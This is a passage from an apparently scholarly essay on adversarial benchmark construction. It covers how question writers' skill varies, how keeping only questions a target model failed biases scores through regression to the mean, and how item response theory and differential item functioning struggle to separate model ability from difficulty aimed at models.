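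This is this section's best evidence on skill at writing clear questions. Sung and colleagues attribute the higher quality of the trivia experts' questions to their familiarity with the conventions of a fair question. The experts also know more trivia, which may have helped them notice when a question had a second possible answer. The percentages measure only whether questions were acceptable, so the students' acceptable questions may have been just as hard for models as the experts'.

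Eight human teams and four computer systems then answered the 184 questions. The counts below combine all the writers.

| | No computer system answered correctly | At least one system did |
|---|---|---|
| **No human team answered correctly** | 73 | 8 |
| **At least one human team did** | 90 | 13 |

The 90 questions in the lower left are closest to what the writers wanted. One asked which islands a German admiral named after an English captain, and not after the librettist of *HMS Pinafore* or the announcer of *Jeopardy!* The answer is the Gilbert Islands, because the captain, the librettist and the announcer are all called Gilbert. But even after editing, the writers had made another 73 questions too hard for the people as well as the machines.

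The table also favors the humans, because a question counts as answered if any of eight human teams got it right, while the machines had only four chances. Sung and colleagues give a second breakdown, based on statistical estimates of how difficult each question was for each group. By that measure, 39% of the questions stumped only the machines, 36% stumped both groups, 13% stumped only the humans, and 11% were easy for both. One question that stumped only the humans was about an early Adidas Yeezy shoe design with a space-themed name.

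QANTA's *2023 Human vs. Computer Open* (2023), which appears to be one of the two rounds, offered $500 to the best writer. The scoring rewarded questions that distinguished strong players from weak ones, gave humans the advantage, covered varied subjects and passed editorial review. Unlike the teams in the 2022 contest, these writers therefore had a reason to write clearly.

### Practice against an improving model

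Writers who work on a project for months should improve, but the usual way of collecting adversarial data hides this improvement. For *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) hired 20 people to write text that a hate speech detector would misclassify as harmless or hateful. They worked in four rounds over four months, and the target model was newly trained for each round, as on Dynabench.

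The share of entries that tricked the detector fell from 54.7% in the first round to 34.3%, 27.8% and finally 27.7%. Vidgen and colleagues report that the detectors improved over these rounds, even though the writers also became more skilled and their entries harder.

That is plausible, since the writers received extensive training and feedback. In discussion sessions, they described adjusting their entries to each detector's responses, which is how a writer learns about a particular model. But Vidgen and colleagues didn't measure the writers' improvement separately, and cite as evidence the detectors' lower scores on text from later rounds. The final detector scored 92 out of 100 on first-round text and 76 on fourth-round text, but it had trained on examples from the first three rounds. The original detector scored higher on the later text, with 45 on text from the first round, when it was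 the target, and 61 on text from the fourth.

The instructions also changed. In the second round, the researchers gave the writers a list of known weaknesses in hate speech detectors, and in later rounds they asked the writers to take inspiration from real hateful websites. If the same writers had attacked the original detector again at the end, the change in their fooling rate would have been much better evidence of what they had learned, though it would still have included the effect of the new instructions.

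The study does provide good evidence that writers differ in style. A detector did well on new text by writers in its training data, but substantially worse on text by other writers from the same project. Two writers with the same fooling rate can therefore produce tests that differ in difficulty for a later model, depending on whose writing it trained on.

### Results with newer models

All these studies used models far weaker than today's best, so they can't show how much question writers differ in skill against current models. The gap between writers could have grown, if only a few experts can still find questions that models get wrong, or shrunk, if even experts rarely succeed.

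Fooling rates for individual writers against newer models are scarce. QANTA's *2025 Competition Results* (2025) names the writers of the three most adversarial question sets but gives no rates, so it is unclear how much better they did than the other writers. One of the three, Jaimie Carlson, also built the competition's top AI system. Knowing how such systems work may have helped Carlson write questions that defeat them, but a single case is only suggestive. The sets also differed in subject. Carlson's was on spatial reasoning and Noah Sheidlower's was on music, and either subject might be hard for AI systems regardless of who writes the questions.

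## Questions aimed at one model and selected because it failed

A test built against one model can make that model look worse than an equally capable one for two reasons. Question writers learn the model's tendencies and write questions that exploit them. Test makers also select questions because the model got them wrong, and some of those errors happened by chance and would not recur. Writers' learning was the main factor in *Trick Me If You Can*, adversarial filtering involves only selection, and Adversarial NLI's test sets combine the two.

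*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) replaces 23 reasoning tasks that models had mastered with harder ones, and one of them shows how questions can be written to defeat a particular model's habit. The original task asked whether logical expressions such as "(not True) or False" were true. The researchers made the expressions much longer, but the model they were testing against still answered correctly by turning each one into a line of Python code. They then replaced some of the words "True" and "False" with statements such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa", which Python can't evaluate. Kazemi and colleagues point out that if the model had not used code, they might have stopped at the longer expressions, and the task would have been too easy for any model that did.

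A habit like this is fairly stable, so the target model will usually fail again on questions that exploit it, but accidental failures tend to disappear on a second attempt.

### Running the target again

Let f be the chance that the target model gets a particular question wrong on one run. A run can be a new attempt by the same model, if its answers vary, or an attempt by a new copy trained on the same data from a different random start. The value of f varies across questions. Its average over all candidate questions, E[f], is the share of them that the target gets wrong on average.

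If the runs are independent, the target fails the same question twice with probability f × f, which averages E[f²] over the pool. Among the questions it has failed once, the share it will fail again is therefore

E[f²] / E[f]

Suppose the pool has 500 hard questions with f = 0.9 and 500 easy ones with f = 0.1. On the first run, the target fails 450 hard questions and 50 easy ones, so it scores 50%. The researchers keep only those 500 failures, so the target's first-run score on the kept set is 0%. On a second run, it fails 405 of the 450 hard questions and 5 of the 50 easy ones, or 82% of the kept set. Its score rises to 18% even though the model has not changed. The formula gives the same failure rate, 0.41 / 0.5 = 0.82.

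A second model that also scores 50% on the pool, but whose weaknesses are unrelated to the target's, would score 50% on the kept set. The published results would show 0% for the target and 50% for the second model, even though the two are equally able. Rerunning the target removes 18 points of that gap, which were due to luck. The other 32 points reflect real weaknesses in the target, but the second model has just as many, and nobody selected questions to expose them.

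The formula is equivalent to E[f] + Var(f) / E[f], where the variance, Var(f), measures how much the questions differ in difficulty for the target. If every question had f = 0.5, the variance would be zero, every failure would be due to chance, and the target would return to 50% on the second run. If the target always failed one half of the pool and never failed the other half, it would score 0% on the selected questions on every rerun.

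Most rival models are partly similar to the target. If f is the target's chance of failing a question and g is another model's, the other model fails a share E[fg] / E[f] of the kept set. In the worked example, the other model would score 50% if its weaknesses were unrelated to the target's, 34% if the correlation between them were 0.5, 18% if they were identical, and 82% if they were exactly opposite.

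As a writer practices, the pool of drafts gets harder for the target. If the writer learns the target's habits and 80% of the drafts now have a 90% chance of making it fail (f = 0.9), the target scores only 26% on the pool. It scores 0% on the kept set, as it did before the writer improved, and its score on a rerun of that set falls only from 18% to 12%. Keeping only the failures therefore hides almost all of the writer's improvement.

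Statisticians call the rise from 0% to 18% regression to the mean. *Phantom Gains* (2026) measured it in a different kind of selection. The researchers chose problems that a model had solved between 25% and 75% of the time in eight attempts, then measured each problem again with 128 attempts. The average solve rate rose only from 0.522 to 0.552, but fewer problems than intended were near the middle of the range. The average moved so little partly because eight attempts measure a problem's solve rate much better than one does, and partly because the researchers were not selecting for failure. They also used only the second measurement as their baseline, which is the simplest remedy for adversarial tests too.

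The same thing happens when people select the best model instead of the questions a model got wrong. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, studied public leaderboards, where the top model has usually been lucky as well as good. On one leaderboard with 173 entries and 500 software tasks, they estimate that luck added 0.9 percentage points to the leaders' score of 79.2%. When they split each benchmark's tasks in two, ranked the models on one half and rescored them on the other, the top model's score was off by an average of 2.4 points. Adversarial selection has a much larger effect in the worked example because it acts on single answers, which are far noisier than an average over hundreds of tasks.

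### When several models must fail

Some test makers keep a question only if several models fail it, as Humanity's Last Exam did with its expert-written questions. Whether this makes the test fairer depends on how much the models' weaknesses overlap.

If three equally able targets have entirely unrelated weaknesses, the rule keeps only one in eight questions from the example pool. Each target still scores 18% on a rerun and an unrelated newcomer still scores 50%, so the researchers have discarded many more questions without making the test fairer to the targets. If the targets share all their weaknesses, nearly all the kept questions are hard, and they and any similar newcomer score about 10%.

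Real models probably fall between these extremes. Suppose a fifth of the pool is hard for every model, with f = 0.9. On the rest, each model has its own weaknesses and fails 40% of the questions on average. Every model still scores 50% on the whole pool.

| Targets that must all fail | Share of the pool kept | Each target's score on a rerun | A new model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 50% | 18% | 42% |
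| Three | 20% | 13% | 23% |
| Five | 13% | 11% | 13% |

(For the rerun scores, each model's f on the rest of the pool is 0.9 for 37.5% of the questions and 0.1 for the others.)

If a question is kept only when five target models all fail it, a new model has an advantage of only about two points, because most questions that five models fail are hard for all models. However, writers must produce about eight questions for each one kept. The advantage would shrink more slowly as targets were added if the five models came from one developer and shared weaknesses that the new model lacks.

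Testing questions against more models does not make comparisons with people any fairer, because the questions are still selected only for models' failures. This selection also tends to keep questions with a wrong reference answer, since a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong.

### Beat the AI

The best data on selection come from *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020), the project that supplied Dynabench's first question-answering data. It ran the same writing task against three target models of increasing strength, BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, all trained on SQuAD, a standard set of questions about short passages.

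Crowd workers revised their questions until the target model answered wrongly. Its answers were scored by word overlap, as in the 2022 contest. The researchers kept only the questions that the target model got wrong, 12,000 for each model. For the test portion, they also discarded a question if none of three other people could match the writer's answer.

They report exact match, the share of answers identical to the reference answer, and F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words on a scale from 0 to 100.

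| | BiDAF | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's F1 on ordinary SQuAD questions | 77.5 | 90.3 | 93.6 |
| How often workers beat the target | 59.4% | 47.1% | 44.0% |
| Questions that other people could answer | 88.0% | 85.4% | 82.6% |
| People's F1 on the kept questions | 78.5 | 76.9 | 73.7 |
| Original target's exact match on the kept questions | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Retrained copies' exact match on the kept questions | 11.6% | 18.9% | 16.1% |

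The last row comes from a real rerun of the target, in which researchers trained ten new copies of each model on the same data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the training examples. Exact match rose from 0% to between 11.6% and 18.9%, and to between 10.7% and 19.7% on a second set of kept questions. These gains come from accidents of training in the one copy the workers faced. Exact match is stricter than the rule workers had to beat, so the copies would have scored at least as high by that rule.

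People's F1 scores fell as the target model got stronger, by nearly five points from the questions written against BiDAF to those written against RoBERTa. Their exact match scores did not fall steadily, at 62.6%, 63.9% and 58.7% from the weakest target to the strongest. To beat a better model, the workers apparently had to write questions that were harder for everyone. A low model score on such a test therefore partly reflects general difficulty. A human baseline can reveal this only if people answered the same questions.

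Bartolo and colleagues also tested each kind of model on questions aimed at the others. The scores below are F1 averages over newly trained copies, so chance variation in a single copy doesn't explain them.

| Answering model | Questions aimed at BiDAF | Questions aimed at BERT | Questions aimed at RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 21.3 | 17.3 | 16.8 |
| BERT | 60.5 | 35.9 | 28.9 |
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 43.5 | 26.7 |

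The ranking of BERT and RoBERTa reverses depending on which model the questions were aimed at. RoBERTa leads by 7.6 points on questions aimed at BERT but trails by 2.2 on questions aimed at RoBERTa. The reversal persisted, with smaller margins, when Bartolo and colleagues trained both models on all the adversarial data as well as SQuAD. RoBERTa then scored 65.1 to BERT's 62.2 on questions aimed at BERT, and BERT scored 54.2 to RoBERTa's 52.7 on questions aimed at RoBERTa. They suggest that each class of model may have its own weaknesses.

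However, most of what makes these questions hard also affects models they were not aimed at. BiDAF did worse on questions aimed at either of the stronger models, BERT and RoBERTa, than on those aimed at BiDAF itself. BERT scored 31.6 points lower on questions aimed at RoBERTa than on those aimed at BiDAF.

### Filtering with eighteen models

Hiring human writers to repeat this experiment with many target models is too expensive, but filtering costs little. Phang and colleagues used their 18 models as targets to filter four test sets, two on natural language inference and two on common sense. For each target, they trained many simple classifiers on the target's internal representations of the questions and removed the questions that the classifiers usually got right. They then trained full versions of all 18 models separately and scored them on the remaining questions.

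Filtering with stronger target models left harder questions. Most models had scored between 80% and 90% on one inference set, but after the strongest target had filtered it, no model scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing. Scores were then so close together that a few questions could change a model's rank. Some of the instability in the rankings is therefore noise that would appear on any test where every model scores close to chance. On the common sense sets, where scores stayed well above chance, stronger models still tended to rank higher, but the order continued to depend on the target.

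When the target and the tested model shared a base, meaning that both came from the same pretrained model, almost every tested model fell several places on the filtered questions, and none rose. Noise can't explain this, because random errors would have moved some models up. Phang and colleagues had trained the filtering and tested versions separately, so these losses, like the reversal between BERT and RoBERTa, come from weaknesses that remain after retraining.

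There is less evidence from human writers, because only two of the 18 models had been targets in question-writing projects. On the later rounds of Adversarial NLI, most models scored about as well as guessing, but RoBERTa, the target, scored markedly worse. The formula predicts this when a model has stable weaknesses, because the target tends to repeat the wrong answer that got the question selected, whereas a guess has a one-in-three chance of being right on every question.

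Filtering also favors questions whose reference answers are in doubt. Five people had labeled each inference question, and at least three had to agree on the answer. Questions that the filter removed immediately had high agreement, whichever model it targeted. Among those that remained, agreement was lower when the target model was stronger. Phang and colleagues can't tell whether these questions were difficult, ambiguous or mislabeled. In any of these cases, a careful person would often miss the reference answer too, so filtering by model failure would lower a human baseline measured on the same questions. Combining several target models might make the filtering less unfair to each of them, but Phang and colleagues expect that this would not solve the problem of doubtful answers, because filtering favored questions with low agreement whichever model was the target.

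### Questions that defeat other models

Adversarial questions seem to be hard for models other than their target too, which suggests that the failures are not mostly peculiar to the target. In the trivia competition that Sung and colleagues ran in 2023, the writing interface used two small language models, DistilBERT and T5, and search systems including DPR. ChatGPT was too slow to include in the interface, but it still got most of the questions wrong.

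| | DPR answered correctly | DPR answered incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT answered correctly** | 2% | 32% |
| **ChatGPT answered incorrectly** | 1% | 65% |

(These figures give ChatGPT an accuracy of 34%, though Sung and colleagues put it at 40% elsewhere in their article.)

Sung and colleagues take the 65% of questions that both DPR and ChatGPT got wrong as a sign that questions written with DPR's help often stump ChatGPT too. But DPR got 97% of all the questions wrong, so it was bound to miss nearly every question that ChatGPT missed. ChatGPT got 66% of all the questions wrong and 67% of the ones DPR missed. If the two systems' failures were unrelated, both would still have missed about 64% of the questions.

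ChatGPT's overall failure rate is better evidence of transfer, but it is hard to interpret without ordinary questions by the same writers for comparison. Once they had finished, the writers could see on a leaderboard whether their questions had stumped ChatGPT, and those who wrote in both rounds could have learned from it. Many of the questions were also too hard for any human team to answer.

Difficulty can also transfer in only one direction. In *Trick Me If You Can*, questions written to fool the retrieval system were also hard for the neural network, but those written to fool the neural network were not similarly hard for the retrieval system.

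*Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (2026) tested whether AI writers are especially good at defeating models from their own family. It used GPT, Claude and Gemini models to write scenarios meant to push AI referees of a role-playing game into wrong rulings. The raw results seem to show strong family effects in opposite directions for GPT and Gemini. Scenarios by GPT models succeeded against GPT referees only 3.5% of the time, compared with 19.3% for scenarios by other families. Gemini's scenarios succeeded against Gemini referees 14.9% of the time, compared with 3.5% for scenarios by other families.

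These differences came from the writers' strength. Gemini's attacks were the most successful against every family, at 17.0% on average, while GPT's succeeded only 2.1% of the time. After the researchers adjusted for writer strength and referee robustness, attacks within a family succeeded between 0.88 and 1.11 times as often as expected, so they found no consistent family effect. Phang and colleagues did find a family effect, but their questions had been kept because a related model failed them. Sharing a family with the writer may matter much less than sharing one with the model whose failures were used to select the questions, but the two studies are too different to settle this.

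### Tests built against named models

Several recent tests were developed using named models, so readers can check whether those models score unusually low. In *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, Kazemi and colleagues revised each task until two Gemini models, one of them specialized in reasoning, scored below 70% on it. They warn that the test may not compare these models fairly with others, but expect the problem to fade as newer versions replace the two Gemini models.

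The reasoning target scored 20.2% overall, well behind OpenAI's o3-mini at 44.8% but ahead of DeepSeek R1 at 6.8%. These scores show no obvious penalty for being the target, but the comparison is weak. The overall score is a type of average that drops sharply when a model does very badly on individual tasks, and DeepSeek R1 scored zero on two of the 23. There is also no unselected test to show how the models should have ranked, because the best models already score above 90% on the older version. The selection rule was also mild, because Kazemi and colleagues adjusted whole tasks instead of keeping individual questions that a target had failed, so accidental failures had little chance to accumulate.

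OpenAI's SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, used a stricter rule. Each writer saw answers from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep a question only if at least one answer was wrong (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). In the worked example, the target would score 30% on a rerun if a question needed at least one failure in four runs to be kept, compared with 18% if a single run decided.

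To check whether the questions were hard only for the targeted models, Wei and colleagues also tested Claude models, which should do well in that case. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and GPT-4o 38.2%, so the questions were evidently hard for both. But Claude declined to answer 35% of them, while GPT-4o declined only 1%. Of the questions they attempted, Claude got 44.5% right and GPT-4o 38.0%. Claude therefore scores lower if unanswered questions count as wrong and higher if they are excluded, so the check can't rule out that the questions moderately disadvantage OpenAI's models.

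A later revision of the test provides a better comparison, because the same models took both versions. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut SimpleQA from 4,326 questions to 1,000. They removed near-duplicates and faulty questions, balanced the topics, and favored questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly. Finally, they dropped 73 questions that all the leading models could answer, which alone lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 58.4 to 55.6.

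The scores below combine accuracy on all questions with accuracy on those the model attempted.

| Model | Relation to the selecting models | SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | One of the three | 38.4 | 34.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Newer model in the same family | 32.3 | 28.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Newer model in the same family | 23.1 | 18.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Newer model in the same family | 29.6 | 28.2 |
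| DeepSeek R1 | Different developer | 31.9 | 33.3 |
| o4-mini | Same developer as GPT-4o | 20.5 | 23.4 |

Average scores across the 13 models hardly changed, because removing faulty questions made the test easier and selecting hard ones made it harder. Only GPT-4o and the two Claude models had statistically significant drops in their scores. These drops changed the rankings. Claude Opus 4 went from slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1 on the original test to five points behind it on the revised one, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell behind o4-mini.

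The clearest sign of a penalty in a recent test is a drop of only about four points, and the newer Gemini models' scores barely moved. The new balance of topics and answer types may explain some of the changes. The Claude models left about 65% of the questions unanswered, so their scores rest on fewer attempts.

A test maker can avoid this problem by selecting questions with models other than the ones being scored. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a set of 2,104 factual questions that five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had all failed. The researchers chose open models to avoid biasing the selection against the commercial models they planned to score. As a result, no scored model was guaranteed to get 0%, and accuracy ranges from 15.7% for Grok 4 Fast to 76.4% for Gemini 3 Pro. Commercial models that share weaknesses with the five will still be at a disadvantage.

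One commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did influence the selection. With access to a search engine, it supplied the provisional answers used to judge whether the open models had failed, and it also graded the final test. Three people checked every answer, which limits any advantage this gave the Gemini models, but those models got the two highest scores.

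## Putting humans and models on one scale with item response theory

Someone who scores 60% on hard questions may know more than someone who scores 80% on easy ones, but you can't tell from the percentages alone. People and models also rarely answer the same questions. In *Trick Me If You Can*, for example, the players heard only a small sample of the adversarial questions.

Item response theory is a family of statistical models that psychologists developed for exams. The models use a record of who answered which questions correctly to estimate each answerer's ability and each question's difficulty on one scale. This corrects for questions that are hard for everyone. But adversarial questions are meant to be hard only for AI models, and correcting for that requires information that the answers don't contain.

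### The two-parameter model

The most common version gives the probability of a correct answer as

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(β − θ)))

Here β is the answerer's ability, θ is the question's difficulty, and γ is its discrimination, which measures how sharply success rises with ability. The "two parameters" are the question's, θ and γ. (Psychometrics texts, including *Measurement Induced Confounding* (2026), often use θ for ability instead.)

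Suppose a human has ability β = 1, a model has ability β = 0.5, and a question has difficulty θ = 0.5 and discrimination γ = 2. The model's ability equals the question's difficulty, so its chance of answering correctly is 50%. The human's ability is 0.5 above the difficulty, so the human's chance is 1 / (1 + exp(−2 × 0.5)), or 73%. If γ were 0.5, the human's chance would be only 56%, and the question would barely separate the two. If γ were 0, everyone would have a 50% chance.

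When γ = 1, one extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7, whatever the answerer's starting ability. It raises a 50% chance of success to 73%, but a 73% chance only to 88%. Equal differences in ability can therefore produce unequal differences in percentages, especially near 0% and 100%.

### Estimating ability, difficulty and discrimination

The data form a table with a row for each answerer and a column for each question, with a 1 for a right answer and a 0 for a wrong one. A program looks for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make this table as probable as possible. It can start with abilities based on raw scores, use them to estimate the questions' parameters, use those parameters to improve the ability estimates, and repeat until the estimates barely change. It skips empty cells, so answerers don't all have to answer the same questions, provided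 there is enough overlap to link them.

The scale has no natural zero. Adding 3 to every ability and every difficulty leaves each β − θ unchanged, so every predicted probability stays the same. Researchers usually choose the zero by convention, for instance by setting the average ability to 0.

The method can't give a finite ability estimate for a test-taker who gets every question wrong, because a lower ability always fits the answers better. The target model is in this position on any question set that contains only its failures. Researchers can get a finite estimate by assuming in advance that extreme abilities are unlikely, but the target's estimate then depends largely on that assumption.

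Discrimination, γ, helps to find bad questions. If strong answerers do no better on a question than weak ones, the program gives it a low γ, and ambiguity is a common reason. *AUDITA* (Kabir, Kurdydyk and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an older test of audio understanding, where the question "What animal is making the sound?" accompanies a recording of both a bird and a dog. A careful listener could give either answer, so success depends on luck.

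Low discrimination can have other causes. Kabir and colleagues found it in questions such as "Is someone laughing?", which people can often answer correctly without hearing the recording. If the reference answer is wrong, γ may be negative, because the answerers who know the most are marked wrong. An editor still has to read the question to find out what is wrong with it.

### One difficulty for everyone

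The item response model gives each question a single difficulty, so it assumes that a human and an AI of equal ability are equally likely to answer it correctly. Psychologists call this assumption measurement invariance, and *Position* (2025), a paper that argues against evaluating AI with human tests, describes it as necessary for valid comparisons between populations.

A question has group-specific difficulty if it is harder for one group than for another of equal ability. Psychometricians call this differential item functioning. For example, a mathematics question in complicated English may be harder for people who speak English as a second language than for native speakers who are equally good at mathematics. A difference in scores alone doesn't show group-specific difficulty, since a less able group will do worse on fair questions too. Wallin and Huang (2026) add in their review of the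 methods, *Differential Item Functioning*, that such a question isn't necessarily unfair, but its content still needs a closer look.

Adversarial writers try to create the group-specific difficulty that exam boards try to remove. The writer who replaced Karl Ferdinand Pohl's name with his job, for example, wanted to make the question harder for the computer without making it harder for people.

Suppose a human and a model both have β = 1. Every question has γ = 1 and, for humans, θ = 1. Half of the questions contain a trick that makes them 2 units harder for the model. The human scores 50%. The model scores 50% on the ordinary half and 12% on the other, or 31% overall. An analyst who assumes that every question has θ = 1 for everyone will look for the ability that produces a score of 31%:

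β = 1 + ln(0.31 / 0.69) ≈ 0.2

The analysis reports the model as 0.8 units less able than the human, although the two are equal.

The model's estimated ability also depends on the question writer's skill. The same calculation gives an ability of 0.85 if a novice's tricks work on only 10% of the questions, and −0.68 if an expert's tricks work on 90%. The model is the same in both cases, so the writer's skill affects the ability estimate just as it affects the percentage score. Adding a term for the writer can help, but only if the study design allows researchers to estimate it.

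Discrimination can mislead in a similar way. If people score higher than models on most of a test, the analysis gives them higher abilities. A question that most people answer correctly and every model fails will then appear to discriminate well, even if expert humans do no better on it than novices. High discrimination could therefore mean that the question separates strong answerers from weak ones, or just that it separates people from machines.

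A shift of 2 units is large but plausible. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares how difficult benchmark questions are for language models in English and in other languages. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, an average of 48% of the questions differed significantly in difficulty from the English versions. On MMLU the average was 32%, but for Swahili it was 69%. For a model with a 50% chance of success, the shift in difficulty on the affected questions changed that chance by about 38 percentage points, the same as the drop from 50% to 12% in the example. Those shifts came from a change of language, without anyone trying to defeat a model.

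### Why the answers can't separate ability from difficulty

The obvious remedy is to give each question one difficulty for humans and another for models. This fails if every question is harder for models by the same amount, d. The model's chance of a correct answer is then

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(β − (θ + d)))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ((β − d) − θ)))

The ability β and the extra difficulty d appear only as β − d. Adding the same number to both leaves β − d unchanged, so the probability of every possible set of answers also stays the same. Collecting more answers gives a more precise estimate of β − d but can't separate β from d.

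The table applies this to questions with θ = 1 and γ = 1, on which a human with β = 1 scores 50%.

| Model's ability (β) | Extra difficulty for models (d) | β − d | Model's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 12% |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 12% |
| −1 | 0 | −1 | 12% |

The same answers fit both the first and last rows. In the first row, the model is as able as the human, but the writer has aimed every question at the model's weaknesses. In the last row, the questions are equally hard for both, and the model is less able.

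The problem remains if the extra difficulty varies from question to question, because adding c to the model's ability and to every question's extra difficulty still leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items*, show that for a standard two-group model with at least three questions and very large groups, this shift is the only thing the data can't determine. Wallin and Huang add that if discrimination can also differ between the groups, the data can't determine the size of a unit either.

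The data can show how difficult questions are relative to one another. Bechger and Maris (2015) based a statistical test on this, defining differential item functioning by the relative difficulty of pairs of questions instead of the difficulty of each one. In the earlier example, a large enough study would show that half of the questions are 2 units harder for models relative to the other half. It could not show whether that half is unusually hard for models or the other half is unusually easy for them. The model may have β = 1, with tricks making half of the questions 2 units harder for it, or β = −1, with the other half 2 units easier for it.

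### Anchor questions

Researchers therefore need outside information, which usually comes from anchor questions. People wrote these questions without reference to any model, and researchers assume they are equally hard for humans and models of equal ability. Suppose the model in the table also answers a large set of anchors with θ = 1 and γ = 1. If it scores 50% on them, its ability is 1, so the adversarial questions must be 2 units harder for models. If it scores 12% on the anchors too, its ability is −1 and the adversarial questions have no extra difficulty. One valid anchor is enough in theory, but the estimate would be very noisy, so in practice researchers need many.

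A question written without models in mind isn't necessarily as hard for them as it is for humans. Models may have memorized an old exam question, for example, and the opening clues in ordinary quizbowl favored computers. Wallin and Huang give an example of what happens when an anchor is wrong. Three of their five questions are fair, and the other two are easier for one group by 0.6 and 0.8 units. If an analyst uses the question that is 0.8 units easier as the anchor, the group appears 0.8 units more able than it is, and the three fair questions appear 0.8 units harder for it.

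If language models had memorized an anchor question, the analyst would overestimate their ability, and ordinary questions would look as if someone had written them to fool models. A study that uses old, public questions as anchors could therefore exaggerate how adversarial its new questions are.

Some methods need no anchors and instead assume that most questions are fair. One chooses the scale that minimizes the sum of the absolute group differences. When all questions discriminate equally, this amounts to treating the median question as fair. In Wallin and Huang's example, the median difference is zero, so the method finds the right answer. Chen and colleagues show that it works whenever more than half of the questions are fair. That assumption is reasonable for a school exam, where reviewers expect to find only a few faulty questions.

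The method could be badly wrong on an adversarial test. If 60% of the questions are 2 units harder for models, it treats those questions as fair. It then reports a model with β = 1 as having β = −1 and flags the other 40% as unusually easy for models. The method is less likely to detect the problem when writers succeed more often at making questions harder for models.

The same obstacle arises in cross-cultural research. *Differential Item Functioning via Robust Scaling* (2022) concerns tests of human development that researchers translate or adapt for new populations. The researchers can't assume that only a few questions are unfair, or reliably identify the fair ones in advance.

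### Comparing humans and chatbots question by question

Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026) describe the first study they know of that applies these methods to chatbots' exam answers, in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*. They used a 22-question chemistry test taken by 931 high school students and the 40-question mathematical section of a university entrance exam taken by more than 4,800 people. Six chatbots (older and newer versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude) took each test 20 times.

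For each question, the researchers compared chatbots and people who had the same score on the rest of the test. They flagged the question if the two groups' chances of answering correctly still differed statistically significantly and by a meaningful amount. They flagged ten of the chemistry questions, of which four favored the chatbots and six favored the students. They also flagged ten of the entrance exam questions, of which six favored the chatbots and four favored the human test takers.

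On the chemistry test as a whole, the students averaged about 71% and the chatbots 76%. On single questions, the differences were much larger:

| Chemistry question | Students | Chatbots | What the question required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 48% | 98% | Applying conservation of matter to a whole experiment |
| 16 | 43% | 92% | Keeping track of concentration through several steps |
| 6 | 92% | 48% | Interpreting simplified diagrams of particles in solution |
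| 15 | 78% | 37% | Seeing what "measured under the same conditions" implies about gas volumes |

Two chemistry experts concluded that the chatbots did well on questions that called for applying a formal rule and avoided wrong options that reflected common student misconceptions, but did worse on diagrams, subtle wording and long calculations. The experts knew which group each question favored before they explained why, and they didn't examine the unflagged questions, so their explanations are best treated as hypotheses.

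To check for false alarms, Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with random groups of human test-takers 50 times and repeated the analysis. On the entrance exam, the method flagged nothing. On the chemistry test it was mostly reliable, but it wrongly flagged a few questions that discriminated poorly, including one of the ten. A second, simpler method raised many more false alarms. The published table for that method reverses the direction for all 20 questions, which looks like a labeling error, since the chemistry scores agree with the first method.

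These tests were not adversarial, so the difficulty of a question can differ widely between humans and models even when nobody intends it to. But the 120 model runs came from only six chatbots, so they were not independent test-takers, and the older and newer versions formed two distinct clusters of ability.

The method also has the identification problem. As Wallin and Huang point out, matching people and chatbots on the rest of the test uses the rest as the anchor, and so assumes that it is fair. If all 22 questions had been equally harder for chatbots, their scores on the rest of the test would have fallen too. The researchers would then have matched them with weaker students and might have flagged nothing. On a thoroughly adversarial test, finding no flagged questions would therefore be weak evidence that the test is fair.

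Other studies compare the whole pattern of difficulty. *Psychometric Alignment* (2024) proposes estimating each question's difficulty separately for humans and language models, then correlating the two sets of estimates. In simulations with 50 questions, the correlation fell as more questions had group-specific difficulty, even when the groups were similar in ability. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) makes a similar comparison using the questions' rank order. If every question were harder for models than for equally able people by the same amount, neither measure would detect it, however large the gap, because adding the same amount to every difficulty for models changes neither the correlation nor the ranking.

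Averages can also hide differences of this kind. In *Performance of ChatGPT on the Test of Understanding Graphs in Kinematics* (2023), an early chatbot performed about as well as students on all but one of the test's seven learning objectives. But its results on individual questions were much more extreme, and it got many of them almost always right or almost always wrong.

### Several kinds of ability

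Part of what looks like group-specific difficulty may be a difference in skills. A model can be better than people at history but worse at interpreting vague descriptions, so a single ability score would describe neither well. Multidimensional item response theory gives each answerer several ability scores. *Do great minds think alike?* (Gor, Daumé and colleagues, 2024) introduces CAIMIRA, a version of this method for comparing people and AI systems on quizbowl questions.

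In CAIMIRA, an answerer has an ability βₖ on each dimension k, and a question has a difficulty θₖ on each. The question also has relevance weights rₖ, which add up to 1 and measure how much each dimension matters:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ rₖ(βₖ − θₖ)))

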